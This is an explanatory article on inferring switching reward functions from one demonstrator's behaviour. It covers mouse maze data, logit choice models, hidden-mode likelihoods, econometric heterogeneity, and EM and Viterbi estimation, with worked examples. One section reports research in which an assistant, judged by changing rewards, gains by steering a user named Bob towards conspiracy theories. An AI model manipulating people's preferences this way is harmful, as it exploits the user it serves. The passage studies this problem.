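# Inferring switching reward functions from one demonstrator's behaviour

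## Reward inference and the assumption of one fixed reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants, expressed as a reward function, from a record of its behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. The observed agent, or demonstrator, can be a person, an animal or a machine, and most inverse methods assume that a single reward function governs its behaviour throughout the record. Switching models instead let the demonstrator move among several reward functions, so the analyst has to infer the rewards, the rule for switching and the moments of switching from the same record.

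The behaviour of mice in a maze is a simple case where the assumption fails. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a home cage to a dark maze with 63 forks and 64 dead ends. They let ten mildly water-deprived mice come and go freely, one at a time, for seven hours each. A port at one dead end released a drop of water when poked, then nothing for 90 seconds. After drinking, a mouse generally left the port to explore or go home, although nothing forced it to. Later in the night, the mice often ran to the port and back out without a wrong turn.

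A reward that depends only on the mouse's location and what it does there cannot easily produce that round trip. With such a reward, the best behaviour also depends only on location, so the mouse has fixed probabilities of heading towards the port and towards the exit at each fork. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so their product is at most 1/4. The shortest route passes the same six forks going in and coming out, so the chance of a faultless round trip is at most (1/4)^6, or 1 in 4,096.

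On the switching account, the mouse wants water for a while and then wants something else. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) fits such a model to the same maze. One mode, labelled "thirsty", leads along the shortest path to the port, and another, labelled "tired", leads back to the entrance. A serious alternative is to keep a single reward and add more to the description of the situation, such as whether the mouse has just drunk. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) starts from the observation that animals decide on the basis of their history as well as their current state. A change in what an animal wants can therefore look very much like a change in what it remembers.

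### The decision problem and its inverse

The standard description of a demonstrator's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s′|s,a) giving the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the maze, the states are the 127 forks and dead ends, an action is a choice of corridor, and the transitions are deterministic. A mouse makes about 2,000 of these choices an hour. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the demonstrator goes through, s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2 and so on.

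A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The demonstrator's aim is a policy that maximises expected discounted reward, in which a reward t steps away counts γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.9, a drop of water six steps ahead is worth about 0.53 of a drop now. The Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

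Here V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and acting well from then on. For a demonstrator that never errs, V(s′) is the largest Q-value available in s′. Q and V are defined in terms of each other, but because γ is below 1, applying the equation repeatedly from any starting guess converges to the only solution.

In the inverse problem, the analyst sees trajectories, knows the states, the actions and usually the discount factor, and knows or estimates the transitions, but does not know the reward. Predicting the demonstrator in the same surroundings does not require the reward, because the analyst can count how often it takes each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the usual reason for inferring the reward, which is that it allows predictions when the surroundings change and the old frequencies no longer apply. For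 example, an analyst who knows that a mouse wants water can predict where it will go when somebody moves the water port.

Economists have the same motive. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) cite researchers who estimated Danish households' preferences over cars and used the estimate to calculate the effect of tax rates that Denmark had hardly ever tried. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%.

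### Soft-optimal choice and the logit rule

Perfect optimisation makes a poor statistical model. An optimal policy almost always picks a single action in each state, so it gives every other action probability zero, and one stray turn in seven hours would rule out a reward that explains everything else. Most of the models that follow therefore use a soft-optimal policy, which favours good actions without insisting on the best:

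π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

The sum runs over all actions b available in s, and σ sets how noisy the choice is. Suppose three corridors at a fork have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. With σ = 1, the demonstrator takes them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With σ = 0.25, the probability of taking the best corridor rises to about 0.98. Authors often fix σ at 1, which only sets the units of reward, and write π(a|s) ∝ exp Q(s,a).

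Econometricians call this formula the multinomial logit and derive it differently. Daniel McFadden used it in 1973 for one-off choices, and John Rust extended it in 1987 to sequences of choices. In Rust's model, the demonstrator optimises perfectly. Each action a carries a taste shock ε(a), a small bonus or penalty known only to the demonstrator, who picks the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ε(a). The choice looks random to the analyst, who cannot see the shocks.

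The logit form follows if the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with scale σ. Such a shock falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x/σ)), apart from a shift common to all actions. For action a to win with a total of u, its own shock must equal u − Q(s,a), and the shock of every other action b must fall below u − Q(s,b). Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others gives

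(1/σ) · exp(Q(s,a)/σ) · e^(−u/σ) · exp(−W e^(−u/σ)), where W = Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

Integrating over all values of u leaves exp(Q(s,a)/σ)/W, which is the soft-optimal policy. The same distribution gives the value of a state before the shocks arrive, V(s) = σ log W, and this "soft maximum" replaces the ordinary maximum in the equation for Q. Some papers, such as *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), simplify this by choosing actions with the soft rule but computing Q with the ordinary maximum. The resulting policy is close but not identical to the one in Rust's model. When three actions have equal Q-values, the soft maximum exceeds the ordinary maximum by σ log 3.

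Machine learning researchers usually derive the soft-optimal policy by adding a bonus for entropy, or unpredictability in one's actions, which gives the same probabilities as the economic account. Rawat and Rust find the economic account more plausible, because it is unclear why people should care about the randomness of their own policy. The assumption that taste shocks are independent from one step to the next is also explicit in the economic account but not in the entropy one. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and attribute it to computational convenience. If the analyst cannot observe the mouse's thirst, the assumption is plainly wrong, because thirst at one fork is still there at the next. A switching model can be read as a way of letting part of the unobserved taste persist.

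Even without switching, the reward is ambiguous. A soft-optimal policy determines only the differences between Q-values within each state, so an analyst can choose any value v(s) for each state. Cao and colleagues proved that, for any such choice, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy: r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′). With n states and k actions per state, the reward has nk unknowns, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent constraints, leaving n degrees of freedom.

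### Where "locally consistent" rewards come from

Cao and colleagues trace early versions of the inverse problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control behaviour reveals the cost function behind it, and to Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on labour demand. In machine learning, the problem begins with Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell already had models of human and animal behaviour in mind, since the rewards of people and animals are hard to specify by hand.

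Two years later, *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms. Two of the three need the whole policy, and the third needs only a finite set of trajectories. Ng and Russell called the ambiguity of rewards "degeneracy" and handled it with a heuristic. Among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, they preferred one that separates that policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. A standard linear program can find such a reward.

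All of this assumes that some reward makes the behaviour optimal. The two founding papers also left open whether an analyst can still find "locally consistent" rewards when behaviour is strongly inconsistent with optimality, with each reward explaining the behaviour in one region of the state space. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, by Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, takes its title from this question.

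Answering the question literally would not help with the mouse. Suppose we divide the maze into regions and give each region its own reward. Each fork lies in one region, so the mouse still has only one set of action probabilities there, and the limit of 1 in 4,096 still applies. The runs in and out pass through the same places at different times.

Nguyen and colleagues let the reward change along the trajectory. Their example is a driver who takes the highway to lunch and changes route when an electronic toll comes into effect. Earlier methods with several rewards assigned one reward to each whole trajectory, so they could separate a highway trip from a back-road trip but could not represent a driver who turns off halfway. In Nguyen and colleagues' model, the probability of a switch depends on where the demonstrator is, which keeps some of the original focus on regions. An algorithm learns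 the rewards and the switching probabilities together.

### The hidden mode

Switching models are built on the hidden Markov model, a general tool for sequences whose source the observer cannot see. At every step the source is in one of a few modes. It stays in that mode or moves to another with fixed probabilities, and each mode has its own distribution over observations. In a switching model, the hidden mode is the reward function that currently governs the demonstrator, and the observations are the demonstrator's actions. The distribution of actions depends on the state as well as on the mode.

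An invented example shows how inference works. A mouse has two modes, water and home, and keeps its current mode with probability 0.95 at each step, so a mode lasts 20 steps on average. In water mode it steps towards the port with probability 0.9 and towards the exit with probability 0.1, and in home mode these probabilities are reversed. An observer who initially thinks the two modes equally likely, then sees two steps towards the port, will put the probability of water mode at 98%. If the next step is towards the exit, the probability falls only to 61%, because a mouse in water mode is about twice as likely to stay in that mode and step towards the exit as to switch to home mode and do so. A second step towards the exit lowers the probability to 14%.

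That last step also changes the observer's estimate for the step before it. The observer now gives the first step towards the exit a 20% chance of belonging to water mode, down from 61%. The probability that a step belongs to a particular mode, given the observed behaviour, is called the mode posterior. Switching models compute it for every step. A run of consecutive steps in the same mode is called a segment.

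Rosenberg and colleagues used a rule to do something similar. They classified a mouse as walking to water or to the exit whenever it was on a direct path there, and as exploring at all other times in the maze. The water-deprived mice spent 84% of their maze time exploring, and they went on to explore after about 90% of drinks. The rule works because the locations of the water port and the exit are known and direct runs to them are easy to recognise. If nobody has listed a demonstrator's goals beforehand, a method has to infer the modes from the data.

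There are K reward modes, and z_t, a number from 1 to K, is the mode at step t. Mode z has the reward function r_z. Solving the decision problem with r_z gives the Q-values Q_z, and these give the soft-optimal policy π_z(a|s) ∝ exp Q_z(s,a). In the simplest version, each Q_z is computed as if mode z were permanent, so a thirsty mouse is modelled as planning to be thirsty forever. The mode changes according to the transition probability P(z_{t+1}|z_t), which in some models also depends on the state or on the past. With K = 1, the model reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

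At the start, the analyst knows neither the modes nor the rewards and transition probabilities. An analyst who knew the modes could sort the steps by mode and solve K ordinary problems, while one who knew the rewards and transition probabilities could work out the modes with the routine calculation just shown. Trying every possible sequence of modes is infeasible, since 500 steps and three modes give 3^500 sequences, or about 10^238.

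## Switching within a person and fixed differences between people

If a demonstrator never leaves the mode it starts in, only three of those 3^500 sequences remain, one for each mode. Each reward function is then a type that a demonstrator keeps for the whole record, and different demonstrators may have different types. So a dataset can contain several reward functions because one person switches among them or because different people each have their own. Both explanations can use exactly the same policies π_1, …, π_K, but they differ in how long a demonstrator keeps the same policy.

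A model's likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed actions. With types, one hidden draw covers the whole trajectory. If a share ρ_k of demonstrators has type k, the likelihood is

L_types = Σ_k ρ_k Π_t π_k(a_t|s_t)

The sum over types stands outside the product over steps. With switching, every step has its own mode, so the sum runs over sequences of modes:

L_switching = Σ_{z_1,…,z_T} ρ_{z_1} π_{z_1}(a_1|s_1) Π_{t≥2} P(z_t|z_{t−1}) π_{z_t}(a_t|s_t)

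Both formulas omit the state transition probabilities. As long as the mode does not affect these probabilities, they would multiply both formulas by the same factor.

If the probability of staying in a mode is 1, every sequence that contains a change has probability zero, and the switching formula reduces to the formula for types. At the other extreme, the next mode does not depend on the present one, so P(z_t|z_{t−1}) = ρ_{z_t}. The sum over sequences then splits into a separate sum for each step:

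L_memoryless = Π_t Σ_k ρ_k π_k(a_t|s_t)

In this memoryless mixture, the average policy Σ_k ρ_k π_k(a|s) depends only on the state, so by Cao and colleagues' theorem some single reward produces it exactly. An analyst can detect several rewards only if they persist for more than one step, or if restrictions on the form of the reward rule out that single reward.

### Eight choices at one fork

Suppose a demonstrator comes to the same fork eight times and chooses LLLLRRRR. In the left-leaning mode it goes left with probability 0.9, and in the right-leaning mode with probability 0.2. The modes are equally likely at the start, and each persists from one choice to the next with probability 0.9.

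With types, the likelihood is ½ × 0.9^4 × 0.1^4 + ½ × 0.2^4 × 0.8^4, or about 0.00036. It is low because neither type fits both halves of the record. The memoryless mixture goes left with probability 0.55 every time, which gives 0.55^4 × 0.45^4, or about 0.0038. With switching, there are 256 possible mode sequences. The one that changes from left-leaning to right-leaning after the fourth choice contributes ½ × 0.9^4 × 0.8^4 × 0.9^6 × 0.1, or about 0.0071, and all 256 together give 0.0109. The forward-backward algorithm computes this total without listing the sequences. Switching makes the record about 3 times as likely as the memoryless mixture does, and about 30 times as likely as types do.

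Other records give other rankings:

| Choices | Memoryless mixture | Switching | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLLLRRRR | 0.0038 | 0.0109 | 0.00036 |
| LRLRLRLR | 0.0038 | 0.00048 | 0.00036 |
| LLLLRLLL | 0.0069 | 0.0145 | 0.0239 |
| LLLLLLLL | 0.0084 | 0.112 | 0.215 |

The fixed-types model fits best when a demonstrator behaves in nearly the same way throughout, even with one stray right turn. The order of turns affects only the switching model's likelihood, because the other two likelihoods depend only on the number of left and right turns.

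Types do better in the last two rows because the persistence is fixed at 0.9. If the analyst fits the persistence instead, it will move towards 1, and the switching model will fit as well as types do. Types are the special case of the switching model in which the persistence is 1, so a switching model with free transition probabilities can never fit the same data worse. A fair comparison therefore needs a penalty for the extra parameters or the held-out log-likelihood, which measures how well each model predicts behaviour not used to fit it.

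It also needs several choices from the same person. If a thousand people each choose once, all three models predict that about 550 will go left. If each person chooses twice, the expected share going left both times is 30% for the memoryless mixture, 40% for switching and 42.5% for types. But an analyst who does not know the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 still cannot separate switching from types with this data, because types that go left with probabilities of about 0.86 and 0.24 match the switching model's prediction for every pair of choices.

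The two models' predictions differ once there is a third choice. If each person has a fixed type, LLR and LRL are equally likely, whereas the switching model gives them probabilities of 0.083 and 0.064. More generally, with fixed types, a person's first choice is as informative about the hundredth as about the second. With switching, the covariance between two choices shrinks by a fifth with each extra step between them.

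### One intention per trajectory

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) based an algorithm on the likelihood for types in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. They assumed that each trajectory has one unknown intention, out of at most K, and that each intention is a set of reward weights. The algorithm starts from random weights and alternates between two steps. It first computes the probability that each trajectory belongs to each intention's cluster, which is proportional to the cluster's current share times Π_t π_k(a_t|s_t). It then sets each cluster's share to the average of these probabilities and refits the cluster's reward by maximum likelihood, weighting each trajectory by its probability of belonging to that cluster. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, replaced the random start with an initial clustering of the demonstrations by their features.

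Babeş-Vroman and colleagues motivate their model with the example of a driver who goes to the store carefully one day and rushes to a meeting on another. The driver switches goals, but only between trajectories. The model cannot represent that both trajectories came from one person, because it does not use information about who produced each trajectory. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) state explicitly that their demonstrations may come from either one expert doing different tasks or different experts doing the same task.

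Whether a cluster stands for a kind of person or a kind of day therefore depends on how the analyst divides the data. Cutting LLLLRRRR into two trajectories of four choices raises the likelihood under the model with types from 0.00036 to 0.067, about six times what switching achieves on the uncut record. By cutting there, the analyst supplies the moment of the change, which a method that clusters whole trajectories cannot find if it isn't known in advance.

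### The same three cases in econometrics

Economists classify these models by which factors the analyst cannot observe. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* by Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007) starts from Rust's model, which has independent taste shocks. The memoryless mixture belongs with this model because a mode drawn afresh at every step is such a shock, although it shifts the values of all actions together and so lacks the Gumbel form. Types are what economists call permanent unobserved heterogeneity. A switching mode is a serially correlated unobservable, which is a factor that the decision-maker knows but the analyst does not see, and that persists from one period to the next without being permanent.

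The two fields also tend to have different kinds of data. Aguirregabiria and Mira note that economic applications typically have many people and few periods for each, whereas the maze study had few subjects and many periods. Short records make fixed types the natural choice, because there is little time to see anyone change. Keane and Wolpin (1997), for example, modelled schooling and work using a mixture of people with different unobserved abilities. Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, extended such models from a few types to a continuous range and applied the result to the length of taxi drivers' shifts, letting drivers differ in how much they value earnings. Bunting's assumptions rule out a hidden factor that follows a Markov process, so the model can't represent a driver whose need for money changes during the day.

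### True and spurious state dependence

People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, separated two explanations for this. With true state dependence, unemployment itself changes what a person wants or can get, for instance because skills fade. With spurious dependence, people differ in lasting ways, and past unemployment only identifies those who were always prone to it. *Teenage Unemployment* (1979) found that young men with poor early employment records also had poor records later, and framed the question as one of permanent scars or temporary blemishes. A policy that finds jobs for teenagers this year will improve their employment in later years only if the dependence is true.

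A hidden mode is another source of persistence. A mouse keeps heading for the water because it is still thirsty, and its last step towards the water did not cause the thirst. This is spurious dependence in Heckman's sense, even though the cause is temporary. But if drinking ends the thirst, the mouse's own action has changed its mode, so there is true state dependence in the switching rule.

A fixed habit can produce runs of the same choice, so runs alone don't show that anything hidden has changed. A demonstrator that repeats its last choice with probability 0.9 produces LLLLRRRR with probability ½ × 0.9^6 × 0.1, or 0.027, which is more than twice the probability under switching. An experiment could distinguish habit from switching by blocking the right-hand path once. The forced left turn would make another left turn more likely if the demonstrator has a habit, but would not affect a mode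 that evolves independently of the action.

An analyst can add past behaviour to the model as a stand-in for whatever they cannot see, but Nakamura and Nakamura (1985) quote Heckman as saying that such proxies give exceedingly poor forecasts of who moves in and out of work. Another option is to estimate a separate reward for every person. When each person makes only a few choices, however, errors in these estimates also distort the shared parameters, and adding more people does not remove the distortion.

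A neater approach removes the types from the calculation. If a person has a fixed probability of going left, whatever it is, all 70 ways of arranging four lefts and four rights are equally likely. Only two of the 70 contain a single change of direction. Fixed types therefore predict that about 3% of people with four lefts will show one clean break, and a much higher share would be evidence of real dynamics. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, extended this idea to people who plan ahead, which is harder because a person's type affects the value of the future as well as the current reward. They showed that the method still works when the last choice is the only link between periods, but that it cannot recover some of the parameters when the time since the last change also matters.

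### People who differ and also switch

The two kinds of variation can occur together. Suppose a share w_g of people belongs to group g, and each group has its own modes and transition probabilities. The likelihood is then

L = Σ_g w_g L_switching(g)

with the sum over groups outside and the sum over mode sequences inside. Groups may share the same modes and differ only in how often they switch. If one group keeps a mode with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.6, their modes last 100 steps and 2.5 steps on average, and a single transition probability would describe neither. Alternatively, they may switch equally often among different rewards. Either way, the combined model is formally a larger switching model, whose hidden state is the pair (group, mode) and whose group never changes. An estimator by the economists Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller allows hidden states of both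 kinds.

Leaving out either switching or fixed differences can badly distort the estimate of the other. According to *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models*, most economists once agreed that unobserved differences between women were very important in explaining why some stayed in employment and others stayed out. In 1999 Hyslop estimated a model with fixed differences, state dependence and an unobserved factor that persists but fades, and the fixed differences became much less important once the fading factor was included. The worked example suggests how this can happen. Over gaps of one, two and three choices, the covariance under switching is 0.098, 0.078 and 0.063. In a short record those figures look fairly constant, so a model with only fixed types will treat the covariance as permanent.

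### Predicting a known person and a new one

After a person chooses RRRRLLLL, the two models make different predictions about that person's next choice. The type model gives a 91% probability that the person is right-leaning, because four lefts and four rights fit that type better in any order, so it predicts a left turn with probability 26%. The switching model gives more weight to recent choices and puts the probability of a left turn at 81%. After LLLL, both models predict another left, with a probability of 90% under the type model and 81% under the switching model. For the choice ten steps after that, the type model still gives 90%, while the switching model gives 58%, close to the long-run average of 55%.

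Both models give 55% for a new person's first choice, but an even split between the modes means something different in each. If people have fixed types, half of them lean left, and a few choices are enough to assign a newcomer to a type, an assignment that will rarely change. If each person switches, everyone leans left half the time, and what the observer learns about a newcomer soon goes out of date. A switching model fitted to one person gives no evidence that anyone else has the same modes.

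### Which of a person's rewards an assistant should serve

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also considered how a learner should act for somebody whose intention is uncertain. They average the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities given the behaviour so far, and find the best policy for that average. If each person has a fixed type, averaging hedges against not knowing which type the person is, and more data will usually make it unnecessary. If a person switches between modes, an assistant can know the current mode for certain and still face a conflict, because the same person will want something else later.

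Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Their formal model resembles a switching model, except that the probability of the next reward function can depend on what the assistant does. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Adding the person's current reward function to the state does not help, because someone still has to decide which reward function to use to evaluate each moment.

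Judging each moment by the reward in force at the time is usually reasonable for hunger and tiredness, but Carroll and colleagues show how it can fail. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but exposure would make him want to. The first exposure gives a reward of −100 and each later one gives +100, so from the third step onwards the assistant gains by converting him. Judging everything by Bob's initial reward avoids this if he starts out uninterested, but if he starts as a believer, it gives the assistant a reason to pull him back whenever he loses interest.

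They compared eight such rules and found that each either permitted objectionable influence or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. The examples are small and invented, so they prove that each rule can fail but don't show how often it would. In these examples, the assistant already knows every reward function and how each one changes, so better inference would not remove the difficulty.

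*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes people who are learning what they want from people whose values really change. A learner still has one underlying set of preferences, much like a type, that an assistant can aim at. When values really change, the later ones need not be better informed or more rational than the earlier ones. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that Carroll and colleagues' model resembles a reward machine, in which the current reward depends on a running summary of past events. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that serving a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves the problem from one user to a population, where people differ from one another and also change over time.

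In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested directly how stable such preferences are. They asked just over 400 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over as long as two weeks. When the same pair came up again, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, which a fixed type with independent noise could produce. But models fitted to a person's separate sessions also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, which independent noise does not explain, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, and the choices alone do not show why. Keswani and colleagues note that these participants could have settled their views, in which case an assistant should follow the later choices, or could have been tired,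 in which case it should not.

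## Learning reward modes and their transitions with expectation-maximization

The analyst knows neither the modes nor the rewards at the start, so expectation-maximization (EM) begins with a guess at the rewards and transition probabilities. It computes the posterior over modes at every step, re-estimates the rewards and transition probabilities with those posteriors as weights, and repeats until the estimates converge. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used this alternation on whole trajectories, and Nguyen and colleagues applied it to single steps.

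The analyst supplies the trajectories, the state transition probabilities, the discount factor and the number of modes K. Each state s has a list of known features φ_s, such as whether it is land or water, and the reward in mode k is a weighted sum of these features, r_k(s) = θ_k·φ_s. EM estimates the weights θ_k, the probability λ_k of starting in mode k, and the probability τ_ij(s) that a demonstrator in mode i changes to mode j on reaching state s, before choosing an action there. When reviewers objected that analysts rarely know the state transition probabilities, Nguyen and colleagues answered that analysts can estimate them beforehand by counting which states follow which actions.

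Each estimate of θ_k gives a soft-optimal policy π_k(a|s) ∝ exp(Q_k(s,a)/σ), computed as if the demonstrator would stay in mode k. To compute Q_k, Nguyen and colleagues value the next state at the average of its Q-values, weighted by each action's probability. For three corridors with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 and σ = 1, this average is 1.58, while the ordinary maximum is 2 and the soft maximum is 2.41. Unlike the ordinary maximum, the average changes smoothly with θ_k, which matters because the algorithm adjusts θ_k using gradients.

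### Computing the mode posteriors

The E-step, or expectation step, holds the current guess fixed and makes two passes through each trajectory. The forward pass computes α_t(j), the joint probability of the first t actions and of being in mode j at step t:

α_1(j) = λ_j π_j(a_1|s_1)

α_{t+1}(j) = π_j(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1}) Σ_i α_t(i) τ_ij(s_{t+1})

The backward pass starts at the last step T and computes β_t(i), the probability of all the actions after step t if the mode at step t is i:

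β_T(i) = 1

β_t(i) = Σ_j τ_ij(s_{t+1}) π_j(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1}) β_{t+1}(j)

Adding up the last forward values gives the likelihood of the trajectory, L = Σ_k α_T(k), again leaving out the state transitions. The mode posterior is w_t(k) = α_t(k) β_t(k) / L. The same quantities give the probability that the demonstrator was in mode i at step t and in mode j at the next step:

ξ_t(i,j) = α_t(i) τ_ij(s_{t+1}) π_j(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1}) β_{t+1}(j) / L

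Each pass adds up K² terms per step, so the cost is proportional to K²T. With 500 steps and three modes, that is 4,500 terms per pass instead of 3^500 sequences. (Nguyen and colleagues start the chain one step earlier, so that a switch can happen on entering the first state.)

Suppose, for example, that the demonstrator at the fork chooses LLRR. As before, the left-leaning mode goes left with probability 0.9 and the right-leaning mode goes left with probability 0.2. Both modes are equally likely at the start, and each persists with probability 0.9.

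| Choice | α, left-leaning | α, right-leaning | β, left-leaning | β, right-leaning | Posterior of left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.102 | 76% |
| L | 0.374 | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.527 | 66% |
| R | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.170 | 0.730 | 14% |
| R | 0.004 | 0.038 | 1 | 1 | 8% |

The forward value 0.374 in the second row is (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1) × 0.9. The likelihood L is 0.0418, the sum of the two forward values in the last row. Given only the first two choices, the second step has a 93% probability of belonging to the left-leaning mode. The two right turns that follow lower this to 66%, because they make it more likely that the demonstrator had already changed mode or was right-leaning all along.

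The pair probabilities ξ give an 11% chance of a change from left-leaning to right-leaning between the first two choices, 52% between the middle two and 6% between the last two. The expected number of such changes is therefore 0.70. EM weights each possible moment of switching by its probability instead of choosing one.

### Updating the rewards and transitions

The M-step, or maximization step, keeps the posteriors fixed and looks for parameters that raise the expected log-likelihood

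F = Σ_k w_1(k) log λ_k + Σ_t Σ_k w_t(k) log π_k(a_t|s_t) + Σ_t Σ_ij ξ_t(i,j) log τ_ij(s_{t+1})

with the sums also running over all trajectories. Each group of unknowns appears in only one of the sums, so the algorithm can improve the starting probabilities, the rewards and the transitions separately. Any gain in F guarantees at least as large a gain in the log-likelihood of the observed actions. The difference between the two gains is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the old and new posteriors and can't be negative.

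The best λ_k is the average of w_1(k) over the trajectories. To find the best transition probability from mode i to mode j at a state s, the algorithm sums ξ_t(i,j) over all arrivals at s and divides this expected count by the expected number of those arrivals in mode i. Nguyen and colleagues state that this takes computation proportional to K²T times the number of states. Since ξ is zero for every state except the one the demonstrator reached, a careful implementation needs computation proportional only to K²T.

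Of the first three choices at the fork, each of which is followed by another, an expected 0.76 + 0.66 + 0.14, or about 1.55, were made in the left-leaning mode. The new probability of leaving that mode is therefore 0.70/1.55, or 45%, up from 10%. If choices at the fork have no later consequences, each mode's new probability of going left is its weighted share of left turns, which is 86% for the left-leaning mode and 25% for the right-leaning one. Together with the new starting probabilities, these changes raise the likelihood from 0.042 to 0.136. However, four choices are far too few to learn from. The likelihood would reach 0.25 if the first mode always went left and ended with probability ½ at each step, and the second always went right and never ended, but the higher likelihood would not make this model more believable.

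When actions have later consequences, no such formula exists for the reward weights, so Nguyen and colleagues use gradient ascent. The gradient for mode k is

g_k = Σ_t w_t(k) · (1/σ) [∇Q_k(s_t,a_t) − Σ_b π_k(b|s_t) ∇Q_k(s_t,b)]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ_k. The bracket compares the features that the chosen action leads to with those that the mode's current policy would lead to on average. If a taxi driver turns towards the expressway more often than the current weights predict, the weight on the expressway goes up, and a step with a posterior of 0.9 pulls nine times as hard as one with a posterior of 0.1. The algorithm then replaces θ_k by θ_k + δg_k, with a line search to choose the step size δ.

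This part takes the most computation. Every change in θ_k changes the Q-values, so the algorithm must solve the decision problem again for each mode at each gradient step. One sweep over n states and m actions takes up to n²m operations, and each solution takes many sweeps. The total grows in proportion to K.

### Cutting a trajectory into segments

After EM has converged, the analyst may want a single most likely sequence of modes. The Viterbi algorithm finds it with a forward pass that takes a maximum where the forward-backward algorithm takes a sum:

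v_1(k) = λ_k π_k(a_1|s_1)

v_{t+1}(j) = π_j(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1}) max_i v_t(i) τ_ij(s_{t+1})

At every step, the Viterbi algorithm records which previous mode gave the maximum. It then starts from the best final mode and follows these records back to the beginning. The whole procedure again takes time proportional to K²T.

For LLRR with the original parameters, the most likely sequence is two left-leaning steps followed by two right-leaning ones, but it accounts for only 50% of the total likelihood. The next most likely sequence, with 22%, is right-leaning throughout. A Viterbi segmentation looks the same whether the best sequence has 50% of the probability or 99%, so the mode posteriors should be shown with it.

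### Predicting switches in states that nobody visited

A separate transition probability for every state has two drawbacks. The analyst learns nothing about states missing from the data, and there are a great many probabilities to estimate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore offer an alternative in which switching depends on a short list of features ψ_s, which can differ from the features in the reward. They pick one mode as a reference, and for every other mode j set

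τ_ij(s) = exp(ω_ij·ψ_s) / (1 + Σ_l exp(ω_il·ψ_s))

where l runs over the modes other than the reference, which receives the remaining probability. This is a generalized linear model of the multinomial logit kind, the same form as the soft-optimal choice among actions. EM fits the weights ω_ij by gradient ascent, and the gradient has a simple reading: each arrival at a state contributes [ξ_t(i,j) − w_t(i) τ_ij(s_{t+1})] ψ, the inferred amount of switching minus the predicted amount, times the features there.

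In the second of Nguyen and colleagues' simulated worlds, the demonstrator either heads for a destination or returns to its origin, and some states contain barriers. The switching features are (1, 1) at a barrier and (0, 1) elsewhere, where the constant 1 sets the base rate. With returning as the reference, the weights for being in destination mode next are (−11, 12) from destination mode and (13, −12) from return mode. At a barrier, the weighted sum of the features is 1 from either mode, so the probability of being in destination mode next is e/(1 + e), or 0.731. A demonstrator heading for the destination therefore switches to returning with probability 0.269, and one that is returning switches to heading for the destination with probability 0.731. Away from barriers, the sums are 12 from destination mode and −12 from return mode, so a switch in either direction has a probability of about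 6 in a million.

The weights apply to features, so the model predicts the same switching probabilities at a barrier the demonstrator never reached as at the ones it did reach. The logit form also needs far fewer parameters than a full table. In the taxi application below, with 193 road segments, two modes and two switching features, it needs 4 weights instead of 386 free probabilities. However, the analyst must have listed the right features. If drivers change their minds near petrol stations and no feature marks petrol stations, the model will spread those switches over other places with similar features.

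### Two grid worlds

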